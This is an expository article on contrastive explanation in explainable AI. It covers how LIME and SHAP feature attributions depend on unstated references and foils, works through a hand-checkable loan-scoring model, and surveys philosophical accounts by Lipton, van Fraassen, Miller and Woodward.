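# Contrastive explanation and feature attribution: should explanations of model decisions state what they are compared with?

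## Feature attributions and the question "why this rather than that?"

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature, such as an applicant's income, contributed to that output. A contrastive explanation answers questions of the form "why this outcome rather than that one?". LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, both compare the case being explained with something else, but the scores that users see often omit this comparison. Researchers disagree about whether the omission matters and which comparison should be given, particularly when an auditor has to rely on the scores to judge whether a model is fit for use.

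Suppose a bank denies a woman's loan application and she asks why. She may want to know why the bank denied the loan rather than approving it. A good answer then identifies what kept her below the bank's threshold, such as an income too low for the sum she requested. She may instead want to know why the bank denied the loan rather than offering a smaller one. Low income is a poor answer to that question, because it is a reason to offer a smaller loan. A better answer might be that the bank lends nothing to people with a credit history as short as hers. Or she may ask why the bank denied her loan when it approved her neighbour's. If the two have the same income and debt, the explanation must be something else on which they differ, however heavily income and debt weighed in the decision.

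Philosophers call the outcome to be explained the *fact*, and the alternative that did not occur the *foil*. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, takes both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton and illustrates them with the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either. The question could also mean why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she, rather than Michael, opened it.

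The *contrast class* is the set of alternative outcomes considered in a why-question. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, cites the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's version, in which a why-question asks why P is the case in contrast to the other members of a set X, and presupposes that P is true and all the others are false. If approval is the only alternative the applicant has in mind, her question has one foil. If she is also considering a smaller loan, or a loan with a guarantor, it has several, and she will seldom say which one she means. Philosophers dispute whether every why-question has a foil, but many do, and their answers change with the foil, which is enough to raise the problem for attributions.

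### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose the bank scores applicants with the following formula and approves anyone who reaches 1.0:

score = 0.05 × income (in thousands) − 0.04 × debt ratio (per cent) + 0.3 × years of credit history

The applicant has an income of 30 thousand, a debt ratio of 45 per cent and 2 years of credit history. Her score is 1.5 − 1.8 + 0.6 = 0.3, so the bank denies the loan. A real lender's model would probably be more complicated. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, that a simple model is its own best explanation. Nobody needs an attribution method to understand this model, but it is a useful test case because anyone can check claims about attributions against it by hand.

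Attribution methods exist for models with hundreds of inputs and no readable formula. Write $f$ for such a model, $x$ for the input and $f(x)$ for the output. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, SHAP and several older methods share one form. Each of them approximates the model by a sum,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_d z_d$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ counts as present and 0 if it counts as absent, $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is what remains when every feature is absent.

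To compute these scores, one has to decide what "absent" means. The bank's formula cannot run without an income, so removing the applicant's income means replacing it with another. The replacement comes from the *reference* (also called the baseline or the background data), which is the input, or set of inputs, with which the attribution compares the actual input. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices: zero for every feature, the population average, a draw from the training data or, for an image, a blurred copy. One also has to decide how to divide an effect that two features produce only in combination. LIME and SHAP deal with both problems in different ways.

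### How LIME works

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the system's outputs on inputs near the actual one. The idea is that a model too tangled to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input $x$ as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

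Here $G$ is a family of models that people can read, usually linear ones, and $g$ is a candidate from it. The weighting $\pi_x$ measures how close another input is to $x$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures the misfit between $g$ and the real model $f$, counting errors close to $x$ most heavily, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, such as the number of features that $g$ uses. The expression selects the candidate with the smallest sum of misfit and penalty.

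1. Redescribe the input as a row of ones, each standing for something a person can recognise: a word in a text, or a patch of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by switching some of the ones, at random, to zeros. For a text this deletes words; for an image it greys out patches.
3. Run the real model on each copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a copy with few changes counts for more than one with many.
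5. Select a small number of features and fit a weighted linear model to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the scores.

An income can't simply be deleted from a loan application, so LIME needs another way to vary it. As *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describes, the standard version of LIME for tables divides each feature into ranges at the quantiles of a data set, by default into quarters. To make a copy of the application, LIME picks a quarter at random for each feature separately and draws a value from it. The sampled income counts as 1 if it falls in the same quarter as the applicant's and 0 otherwise. The applicant's income score therefore roughly measures how much the output shifts when income lies in her quarter instead of elsewhere. It does not measure how much the output rises with each extra thousand, and *Explaining the Explainer* notes that dividing features into ranges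 breaks the obvious link with the model's slope.

The comparison thus depends on a data set that the scores do not show. The user supplies it to LIME, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) points out that it need not be the model's training data. According to *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), the sorting step also makes the samples resemble the whole population more than cases close to the applicant, and only the weighting by closeness makes the explanation more local to her.

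### How SHAP works

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features take the place of the players, and the model's output takes the place of the payoff. A feature's Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

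Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The sum runs over every subset $S$ of $N$ that leaves out feature $i$, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The exclamation mark is the factorial, so $3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$. The *value function* $v$ gives the model's output when only the features in a given subset count as present. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, which is how far the output moves when $i$ is added to the features in $S$.

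If the features are added one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that the features added before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders. The loan model has three features, which can be added in six orders. Income is added first in two of them, last in two, second after the debt ratio in one, and second after the credit history in one. So the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to the empty set, 1/3 to the set containing both other features, and 1/6 to each set containing just one of them.

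Sarpong and Commey use a small model to show what the averaging does. Its output is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1, and the reference sets both to 0. The first input to arrive adds nothing, because the product is still 0, and the second adds the full 1. Each input arrives second in half of the orders, so each receives a score of 1/2. If the model and its output stay the same but the reference sets one input to 1 and the other to 0, the input already at 1 changes nothing when it arrives, so the other receives the full 1.

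The value function leaves the most room for choice. To find the loan model's value when only income is present, one keeps the applicant's income of 30 and takes the debt ratio and years of credit history from the reference. This requires one run of the model if there is a single reference; if there is a set, one runs the model once for each reference and averages the outputs. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that the scores relative to a set are the average of the scores relative to each member. Lundberg and Lee's own definition of SHAP instead averages the model's output over the cases in the data that match the applicant on the features present, here people with her income, so the value also reflects whatever else those people tend to have in common. For practical computation, they then suggest treating the features as independent, which leads back to plain averaging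 over the data. The two value functions agree when the features are independent, but generally differ for loan applicants, whose income and debt tend to move together.

Whatever the reference, Shapley scores obey a sum rule:

$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d = f(x) - f(r)$$

with $r$ as the reference, or with the average output over the references in place of $f(r)$ when there are several. The reason is easy to see. In any one order, the output starts at the reference's value when no feature is present and ends at $f(x)$ when all are, and the marginal contributions are the steps between. They must add up to the whole distance, and so must their averages. The scores divide up a difference between two outputs, never an output taken alone.

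Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores of the additive form that meet three conditions: the scores plus $\phi_0$ add up to the actual output; a missing feature scores zero; and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. As Sarpong and Commey rightly add, this result picks out one correct attribution only after someone has fixed the value function, though people sometimes cite it as if it always did. Calculating the scores exactly also requires the value of all $2^d$ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider impractical beyond about twenty features, so software estimates the scores from samples. One such estimator, Kernel SHAP, fits the same sort of weighted linear model as LIME, but with weights that make the solution equal the Shapley values. LIME's original weights do not guarantee this, and its scores need not meet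 the first condition.

### Output contrasts and input contrasts

When the applicant asks why the bank denied the loan rather than approving it, she compares what happened to her application with something else that could have happened to it. This is an *output contrast*. When she brings up her neighbour, she compares her application with a different one, which is an *input contrast*. Miller makes much the same distinction. For him, "why P rather than Q?" compares the fact with a hypothetical foil in the same situation, while "why P here but Q there?" compares it with an actual event in another situation, which he calls a surrogate. That situation may involve another person, or the same person at another time, as when the applicant recalls that the bank lent to her last year. The reference in an attribution is looser than Miller's surrogate because it can be an applicant who never existed,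 with average values or all zeros.

The two contrasts enter an attribution at different places. Many models have a separate score for each possible outcome, and an attribution for outcome $c$ divides up $f_c(x) - f_c(r)$. The input contrast lies in the choice of $r$. An output contrast changes the function itself: to explain $c$ against a foil $k$, one attributes the margin $f_c - f_k$, and Shapley scores then add up to

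$$[f_c(x) - f_k(x)] - [f_c(r) - f_k(r)]$$

Naming the foil leaves $r$ open, and naming the reference leaves $k$ open.

If a bank can only approve or deny a loan, the foil is whichever outcome did not occur, so only the reference is left to choose. It could be the neighbour, the average applicant, the people the bank approved, or something else. When the model gives a probability of approval, the probability of denial is one minus that, so explaining the denial instead of the approval only reverses the sign of every Shapley score. With more than two possible outcomes, both the foil and the reference have to be chosen. Miller's example is an image classifier that labels a picture as a crow. The beak, feathers and wings all support "crow", but they don't explain why the label is not "magpie", since a magpie has them too. For such classifiers, *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) takes the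 difference between two classes' logits, which are the model's raw scores before they are turned into probabilities, and attributes it to visual concepts. A positive result means that a concept favours the target class over the foil, and a negative result means the reverse.

Much apparent disagreement about whether attributions are contrastive comes from confusing contrasts between inputs with contrasts between outputs. *Contrastive Concept Importance* describes ordinary attributions as answers to a non-contrastive "why P?" because they concern one output class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) likewise classes Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for neural networks, as "pointwise", meaning that it considers no alternative class. Yet Integrated Gradients follows the model's output along a path from a reference input to the actual input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), by contrast, hold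 in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that every explanation has a foil, including those from LIME and SHAP. They locate LIME's foil in the whole collection of altered inputs to which it fits its linear model, but that collection is a reference, not an alternative outcome. An ordinary LIME or SHAP score does involve an input contrast, usually unstated. When there are more than two outcomes, it typically involves no output contrast with a particular foil; Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, explain each class separately.

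### What a safety audit asks of an explanation

A safety audit documents whether a system behaves acceptably and for acceptable reasons. It is done for people other than the system's builders, such as a regulator or a customer. The reasons matter because a system can do well on test data for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it labelled 94 per cent of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern that was accidental to this data set and would not help it classify messages from elsewhere, and nobody could have detected this from the accuracy figure alone.

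In that case the explanation only had to reveal something suspicious. An auditor often has the harder job of showing that a model does *not* rely on something, such as an applicant's sex, and an attribution can then mislead even if it is calculated correctly. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends movers for a removal company and recommends every man and no woman. Its inputs are sex and lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it gives 0.05 to each input. Lifting gets credit, although the model ignores it, because every good lifter in the data is a man, so including the fact that the applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. If the value function instead fills in absent features from the data as a whole, sex gets 0.10 and lifting gets 0. Both sets of numbers are correct Shapley values, and an auditor who sees only the numbers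 cannot tell which value function produced them.

An explanation in an audit therefore has to be true of the model and detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation and see which question it answers. It also has to extend beyond one case. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction from trusting a model, and an audit concerns the model, so the applicant's explanation can be only one piece of evidence among many. The applicant may have a narrower use for it, such as disputing the denial. Jacovi and Goldberg count disputing a decision among the main uses of explanations, along with debugging a model and taking advice from it. For that, she needs an explanation that addresses her own foil.

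People disagree about how much contrasts help with any of this. Some philosophers hold that every explanation needs a contrast, so an attribution without one would be incomplete. The philosopher of science James Woodward holds instead that to explain an outcome is to say how it would change under interventions, which are changes to one variable that affect the outcome only through that variable. Some people who work on attribution methods want every set of scores to come with its reference, while others care more that the scores explain why the fact occurred rather than a named foil. Their critics think attributions are too unreliable to base an audit on, even when the contrast is stated.

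## The view that every explanation needs a contrast

The case for this view begins with questions that have no settled answer until someone supplies a contrast. The philosopher Fred Dretske's 1972 paper "Contrastive Statements" discussed sentences whose point changes with the word the speaker stresses. "The bank denied *her* loan" suggests a comparison with other applicants, while "the bank *denied* her loan" suggests a comparison with approval. Around 1980, Alan Garfinkel and Bas van Fraassen applied the idea to explanation. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells Garfinkel's best-known example, in which a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks. Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. This explains why he robs banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading an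 honest life.

Gijsbers uses the term *contrastivism* for the claim that all explanations are contrastive, and counts van Fraassen, Garfinkel and Woodward among its supporters. David Lewis and Peter Lipton, who did much to work out how contrasts function, did not endorse it. Lewis distinguished contrastive why-questions from plain ones, and Lipton was agnostic about whether anyone can explain a fact without a contrast. Examples like Sutton's can't settle the matter, because however many there are, they don't show that every question is ambiguous.

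### The parts of a why-question

In van Fraassen's analysis, a why-question consists of the fact P, which he calls the *topic*, the contrast class X, and a *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer. As Miller presents it, an answer has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A", where A must be true and relevant to the topic. When the applicant asks why the bank denied her loan rather than approving it, the relevance relation might admit only facts about her application, or it might also admit facts about the bank, such as a decision to cut its lending that month.

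In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) describes a host who says he made his tower 175 feet high to match the age Marie Antoinette would have been in 1930, the year he had it built. An engineer might explain the same height by the strength of the foundations. Both could be answering why the tower is 175 feet high rather than taller, but they differ on what is relevant. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter of the same book, van Fraassen argues that the word "explains" depends radically on context. He sees a theory's explanatory power as a reason to use it, not an additional reason to think it true.

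Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that context alone can't determine what counts as an explanation. Unless van Fraassen limits the relevance relation, anything can explain anything. But if he limits it, he has to accept that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting the observed phenomena, which he would not want to do. This objection doesn't reject contrast classes, but it shows that a true statement and a contrast are not enough for an explanation. We also need to know what makes the statement relevant, which Lewis and Lipton both try to explain in terms of causes.

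### Lipton's difference condition

Every event has many causes. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis describes a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. The availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother also belong to the crash's causal history. For Lewis, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and nobody could give all of it.

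A contrast helps to decide which cause to cite. Lewis's rule was that, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. For example, Lewis visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. His wish to be somewhere he had good friends was also a cause of the visit, but it doesn't explain the contrast, because he had good friends at Oxford too.

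Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that this rule is too permissive. Suppose both universities had invited Lewis. The invitation from Monash would still satisfy the rule, since it would not have caused a visit to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Lipton instead proposes the *difference condition*, under which an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q.

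His main example concerns paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause. Smith contracted paresis and Jones did not, and the question is why Smith did rather than Jones. P is Smith's paresis, Q would have been Jones's paresis, and not-Q is Jones not getting it. Smith's syphilis caused his paresis, and the corresponding event in the history of not-Q would be Jones getting syphilis. If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it does not explain why he developed paresis and Jones did not.

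Lipton points out that his condition resembles John Stuart Mill's *method of difference*, a version of the controlled experiment. The investigator compares two cases that share every possible cause except one. If the effect occurs only where that factor is present, the investigator infers that the factor is a cause. Both depend on an earlier difference between two otherwise similar cases, but Mill's method uses effects to discover causes, while Lipton's condition uses causes to explain effects.

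The loan formula illustrates both how the condition works and its limits. Suppose the applicant's neighbour has the same income (30 thousand) and debt ratio (45 per cent), but 5 years of credit history instead of 2. The neighbour scores 1.5 − 1.8 + 1.5 = 1.2 and gets the loan, and the credit history explains the contrast. But suppose the neighbour instead has an income of 40 thousand and 4 years of credit history, and scores 2.0 − 1.8 + 1.2 = 1.4. Neither difference alone would have been enough to get the applicant the loan, since the applicant would have scored 0.8 with the neighbour's income and 0.9 with the neighbour's credit history.

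Lipton admits that real cases seldom differ in only one cause, and he leaves open how to explain cases where several differences combine or work against each other. Feature attributions give one possible answer. With the neighbour as the reference, the Shapley scores are −0.5 for income and −0.6 for credit history, which add up to the difference between 0.3 and 1.4.

### Does "rather than" mean more than "and not"?

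Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" is equivalent to the ordinary question "Why P and not Q?". If he is right, one can answer it by explaining both P and not-Q, and contrasts have no special role in explanation.

Lipton replies that explaining a contrast can be easier than explaining the fact alone. He went to see the play *Jumpers* one night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out at all. This would be impossible on Temple's reading, since explaining the contrast would include explaining the fact. Miller makes the same point with a program that classifies insects and similar animals by their features. Someone who knows only that the animal in a picture has four wings can't give the full cause of the label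 "bee", but can still explain why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly", because flies have two wings.

The philosopher John Carroll, who sides with Temple, responded that Lipton's preference does explain why he went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, finds this implausible because a preference only ranks alternatives. Someone who hates contemporary plays but loathes older ones even more has the same preference as Lipton, and it would be odd to say that this preference explains why they went to a play.

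Christopher Hitchcock offered a better defence of the idea that contrastive explanations reduce to ordinary ones. On his account, explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while taking for granted that one of the two occurred. If Lipton was going to see either *Jumpers* or *Candide*, his preference is enough to explain which he saw. Gijsbers at first thought that this abandoned Temple's position, because an ordinary why-question does not allow the explainer to take "P or Q" for granted. In his 2018 paper he is more conciliatory and treats contrastive explanations as fragments of a larger, non-contrastive explanation that nobody can ever give in full. Every actual explanation is therefore partial.

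Lipton's example therefore refutes Temple's claim that the two questions are the same, but it does not prove that every explanation needs a contrast. A contrastivist can always give a question a foil by rewriting "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?", but that foil is so broad that it hardly helps anyone choose an answer. The more useful conclusion is that if every actual explanation is partial, people need a way to tell which part they have been given, and a specific foil provides one.

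### Explaining by what did not happen

People often explain an event by something that failed to happen. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) gives the example of milk that went off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The Queen did not put it back either, and the milk would have stayed fresh if she had, yet nobody would cite that as the explanation. The many absences problem is to say why some absences explain an event when countless others do not.

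Taken literally, Lipton's condition does not allow absences as explanations, because it requires something that was present in the history of the fact and missing from the history of not-Q. When Daisy's plant dies because she did not water it, the watering is what is missing from the history of the fact. Lavelle and colleagues therefore amend the condition so that the difference can be either a presence or an absence in the history of the fact. They support this by swapping fact and foil. If one twin gets scurvy on a voyage and the other, who has been eating fresh fruit, does not, we can ask why the first fell ill or why the second stayed well. The fruit explains the second twin's health, and its absence explains the first twin's illness.

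Their solution to the many absences problem is that the foil determines which absences count. The natural foil for the death of Daisy's plant is that it went on living, with Daisy looking after it as usual. The Queen plays no part in that alternative, so her failure to water the plant doesn't explain its death.

Lewis had instead held that we are alive at this moment partly because there is no nerve gas in the air, and that this is true but usually not worth mentioning. Lavelle and colleagues reply that "Why are we staying alive?" normally has no definite answer, because there are so many ways to die and the question does not specify one. If other people are dying of nerve gas, its absence from our own air may explain why we are not. But if we are immune, that explanation is false.

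They also suggest checking such explanations by changing the history of the fact to match that of the foil and seeing whether the foil's outcome follows. If Daisy's plant had a fatal disease and would have died even with water, then the lack of water does not explain its death. This check is hard to do on plants and people but easy on a model, which can be run again with a changed input.

The solution depends on people agreeing about the foil. If Daisy employs a housekeeper to look after her plants, the natural foil changes, and so does the person whose failure explains the death. Lavelle and colleagues also imagine that Clover forgot the milk because of an exciting phone call about a job interview. It is then unclear whether the alternative history should begin with her putting the milk away or with the phone not ringing. So the foil narrows down the absences, but choosing it involves assumptions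 about what would normally have happened.

### Smith, Jones and incompatible outcomes

A fact and its foil are *incompatible* if they can't both be true, as when a bank denies an application rather than approving it. Other contrasts are *compatible*. We can ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, even though both could have. Many philosophers assumed that a fact and its foil must be incompatible, but compatible contrasts seem to be counterexamples.

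Lipton accepts compatible contrasts but thinks they usually serve as substitutes for incompatible ones. When people ask why Smith rather than Jones became ill, they often want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed well. There are many ways he could have stayed well, so mentioning Jones makes the question more definite by holding fixed everything in Smith's past that resembles Jones's.

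For example, the explanation of a famine in India depends on the foil. The drought explains the famine if the foil is India in other years, when food reserves were just as low but there was no drought, whereas the lack of reserves explains it if the foil is other countries that had the same drought. The person asking does not need to know in advance what the two cases have in common.

Gijsbers treats "Why Smith rather than Jones?" as two questions, why Smith got paresis instead of staying well and why Jones stayed well instead of getting it. Each question has its own contrast class of incompatible outcomes, and one generalisation about syphilis answers both. He calls this a "contrast of parallels". On this account, foils are always incompatible with the fact, and Jones's case is a second fact to explain.

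Both proposals allow the comparison with Jones but distinguish it from a comparison between two possible outcomes for Smith. This distinction matters for Lipton's own theory because he concedes that the difference condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. The condition has trouble explaining why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, because there is no second thermometer in which it fell. The same difficulty arises when an applicant asks why the bank denied her loan rather than approving it, because someone has to construct the history in which the bank approved it. A comparison with her neighbour's application avoids this difficulty because that application already exists.

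### How Miller defines the two kinds of question

Miller gives each kind of question a formal definition based on *structural causal models*. Such a model has variables and functions that compute some variables from others. Factors outside the model fix the remaining variables. A *situation* $(M, u)$ is a model $M$ with particular values $u$ for those outside factors.

Miller takes his definition of a cause from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, $X = x$ is an *actual cause* of an event if $X = x$ held and the event occurred, the event would not have occurred had $X$ taken some other value while certain other variables kept their actual values, and $X$ includes no unnecessary variables. A *partial cause* is any part of an actual cause.

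Miller calls a question about a hypothetical foil *counterfactual*. With $\varphi$ as the fact and $\psi$ as the foil, the answer is a pair, $\langle X = x,\ X = y \rangle$, that meets five conditions:

- $X = x$ is a partial cause of $\varphi$ in the actual situation.
- $\psi$ is false in the actual situation.
- $X = y$ would be a partial cause of $\psi$ in some hypothetical situation that the model allows.
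- The two halves of the pair have no value in common, which is Lipton's difference condition.
- $X$ is as large as it can be while meeting the other conditions.

In Miller's example, the program gives the label "bee" to an animal with six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. Flies have the same legs and eyes but no stinger and only two wings. The six legs are a cause of the label, because the program outputs "unknown" if their number changes. But only the stinger and the four wings help to explain why the label is "bee" rather than "fly".

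Both differences are real, but changing only one would not produce the label "fly". An animal with a stinger and two wings matches nothing in the program's table, so the program would output "unknown". Someone who wants to obtain the foil therefore needs to know every difference, though one may satisfy someone who is merely curious.

In a *bi-factual* question, $\psi$ is instead the surrogate, the actual event in another situation. Here $X = y$ must be a partial cause of $\psi$ in that other situation, so nobody has to search for a hypothetical case. Under the loan formula, the applicant would have reached the threshold of 1.0 with an income of 44 thousand, a debt ratio of 27.5 per cent or about 4.3 years of credit history. The question "why denied rather than approved?" leaves open all these alternatives and many combinations of smaller changes, whereas answering "why was I denied when my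 neighbour was approved?" involves only the neighbour's values.

The two situations can also involve different models. If a bank updates its model and the new version denies an application that the old one approved, the explanation can cite the part of the model that changed.

These definitions concern the causes of a program's decision, which may have little to do with the causes of things in the world. For example, the program calls an insect a bee because it has four wings, although having four wings does not make an insect a bee. Miller shows that his definitions are consistent with one another and with several earlier philosophical accounts, including Lipton's, but he does not claim that anyone can prove them correct.

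### Evidence about how people explain

Philosophers' examples show that people can ask contrastive questions, but not how often they do. Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, covers more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and was partly a response to researchers who relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller says that perhaps its most important finding is that people ask for and give explanations relative to some contrast, which they often leave unstated.

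Miller supports contrastive explanation partly by citing an experiment by Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon on how people learn categories. They showed participants items from two categories and asked them either to describe each item or to explain why it belonged to its category. They also varied how many features the categories shared. Participants' explanations depended on the contrast between the two categories. This supports the claim that people use a contrast when they are given one, but it is weaker evidence about explanations in general, because the experiment supplied the second category.

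Studies of software users suggest that people also look for contrasts unprompted. Miller reports that Lim and Dey found "Why not?" questions were important to users of context-aware applications, which adapt to their users' circumstances. Haynes and colleagues found that users of a virtual aviation pilot particularly wanted information about contrast cases. In a study by Wang and colleagues, some intensive-care clinicians using an AI diagnosis system wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. Miller treats this request as a bi-factual question. These studies make it likely that contrastive questions are common, but they don't show that every explanation needs a contrast.

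### What a contrast adds to a list of causes

Most obviously, a contrast helps us choose among true causes. Germund Hesslow, whose work Miller summarises, asks why a barn caught fire. Someone dropped a lit cigarette in the hay, but the fire also depended on oxygen, dry hay and the lack of sprinklers. The cigarette is the better explanation if we compare the barn with most other barns, which also have oxygen and dry hay and lack sprinklers, but do not burn down. If we compared it with a barn that had sprinklers and survived a similar accident, the lack of sprinklers would be the better explanation.

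Selecting causes by contrast has practical value. Lipton imagines a car belching thick black smoke, whose owner somehow gets a complete explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes in that explanation also make the car run normally, so removing one might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to lead the owner to the fault.

Contrastive explanations are also shorter, because they can leave out whatever the fact and the foil have in common. Miller connects this with the philosopher Paul Grice's advice to say as much as the conversation requires, but no more, and to keep to what is relevant. However, the omitted causes still helped produce the fact, and a person with a different foil may need to know them.

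Finally, people tend to ask why when something surprises them, and the foil is often what they expected instead. An applicant who asks why the bank denied her loan rather than offering a smaller one has probably assumed that the bank makes such offers. If it does not, the most helpful answer is to tell her so, because details about her income or debts would not correct her mistake. If she asks only "Why was I denied?", the bank has to guess what she expected.

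An explanation can need a contrast without its quality depending entirely on the audience. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), Woodward thinks context only determines the contrast class. Once that class is set, in his view, the quality of an explanation doesn't depend on who is asking or why.

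## Woodward's view that explaining means saying what interventions would change

On Woodward's account, to explain an outcome is to show how it depends on other things, so that people can work out what would have happened had those things been different. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. At a distance $r$ from the wire, the strength of the field is

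$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r}$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of length and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. Physicists derive this from Coulomb's law by adding up the contributions of many small segments of wire. An older theory, the deductive-nomological model of Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, counts the derivation as an explanation because it deduces the field from a law of nature together with facts about the wire.

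Woodward thinks the derivation explains the field for another reason. The formula lets us calculate how strong the field would be if the wire carried more charge or if we measured from further away. With Coulomb's law, we can also calculate the field if someone bent the wire into a circle or replaced it with a sphere. We also learn that the field doesn't depend on which experimenter made the wire. Woodward calls questions about such changes "what if things had been different" questions, and he holds that answering a range of them is both necessary and sufficient for explaining something.

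Wesley Salmon gave a well-known counterexample to the older theory. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so we can validly deduce that a particular man who takes them won't. But the pills don't explain why he doesn't become pregnant, because he wouldn't have without them either.

### What counts as an intervention

A falling barometer often precedes a storm, and there is a sense in which the storm would not have come if the barometer had not fallen. The reading doesn't explain the storm, though, since a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Turning the dial by hand would neither start a storm nor prevent one. Woodward therefore considers only what would happen if an *intervention* made the change. Ideally, an intervention on $X$ that tests whether $X$ explains $Y$ meets three conditions:

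1. It changes $X$, and nothing else contributes to that change.
2. It affects $Y$, if at all, only through $X$. It doesn't act on $Y$ directly, change causes of $Y$ that lie off the path through $X$, or alter how those other causes affect $Y$.
3. It is not correlated with those other causes of $Y$.

Turning the dial meets all three conditions, and the weather stays the same. A drop in pressure also moves the dial, but it violates the second condition because it causes the storm by another route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the randomised experiment as a standard example of an intervention. But nobody has to carry out the intervention, and a natural process can count as one if it has the right causal history.

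The conditions for an intervention mention causes, so they can't define causation in terms of anything simpler. Woodward accepts this but says the account can still help us find causes. To check whether something is an intervention on $X$, we need to know how it changes $X$ and what else affects $Y$, but not whether $X$ itself affects $Y$.

### Invariance and depth

A generalisation is *invariant* under an intervention if it continues to hold when the intervention changes the variables it mentions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but it is not invariant under putting a penny in the pocket, because that would not turn the penny into a dime. Woodward contrasts this with an equation that gives a plant's height as a weighted sum of the water and fertiliser it receives. If the equation correctly describes the causes, giving the plant more water changes its height by the amount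 the equation predicts. The equation stops holding for extreme amounts, or if someone heats the plant to 1,000 °C, but within its range it can explain the plant's height without being a law of nature.

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, quotes Woodward's full definition of explanation from *Making Things Happen* (2003). To explain why a variable $Y$ has the value $y$, one gives a generalisation $G$ that relates changes in $X$ to changes in $Y$, and states that $X$ has the value $x$. Both must be at least approximately true. $G$ must yield $y$ when an intervention sets $X$ to $x$, and must correctly yield a different value $y'$ under at least one intervention that changes $X$ to another value $x'$.

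One such intervention is enough for a minimal explanation. For Woodward, an explanation is *deeper* if its generalisation is invariant over a wider range of interventions. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body as $v = gt$, where $t$ is the time it has been falling and $g$ is a constant. Newton's law of gravitation gives a deeper explanation because it also lets us work out how fast the body would fall if the Earth had a different mass or the body started far above the surface.

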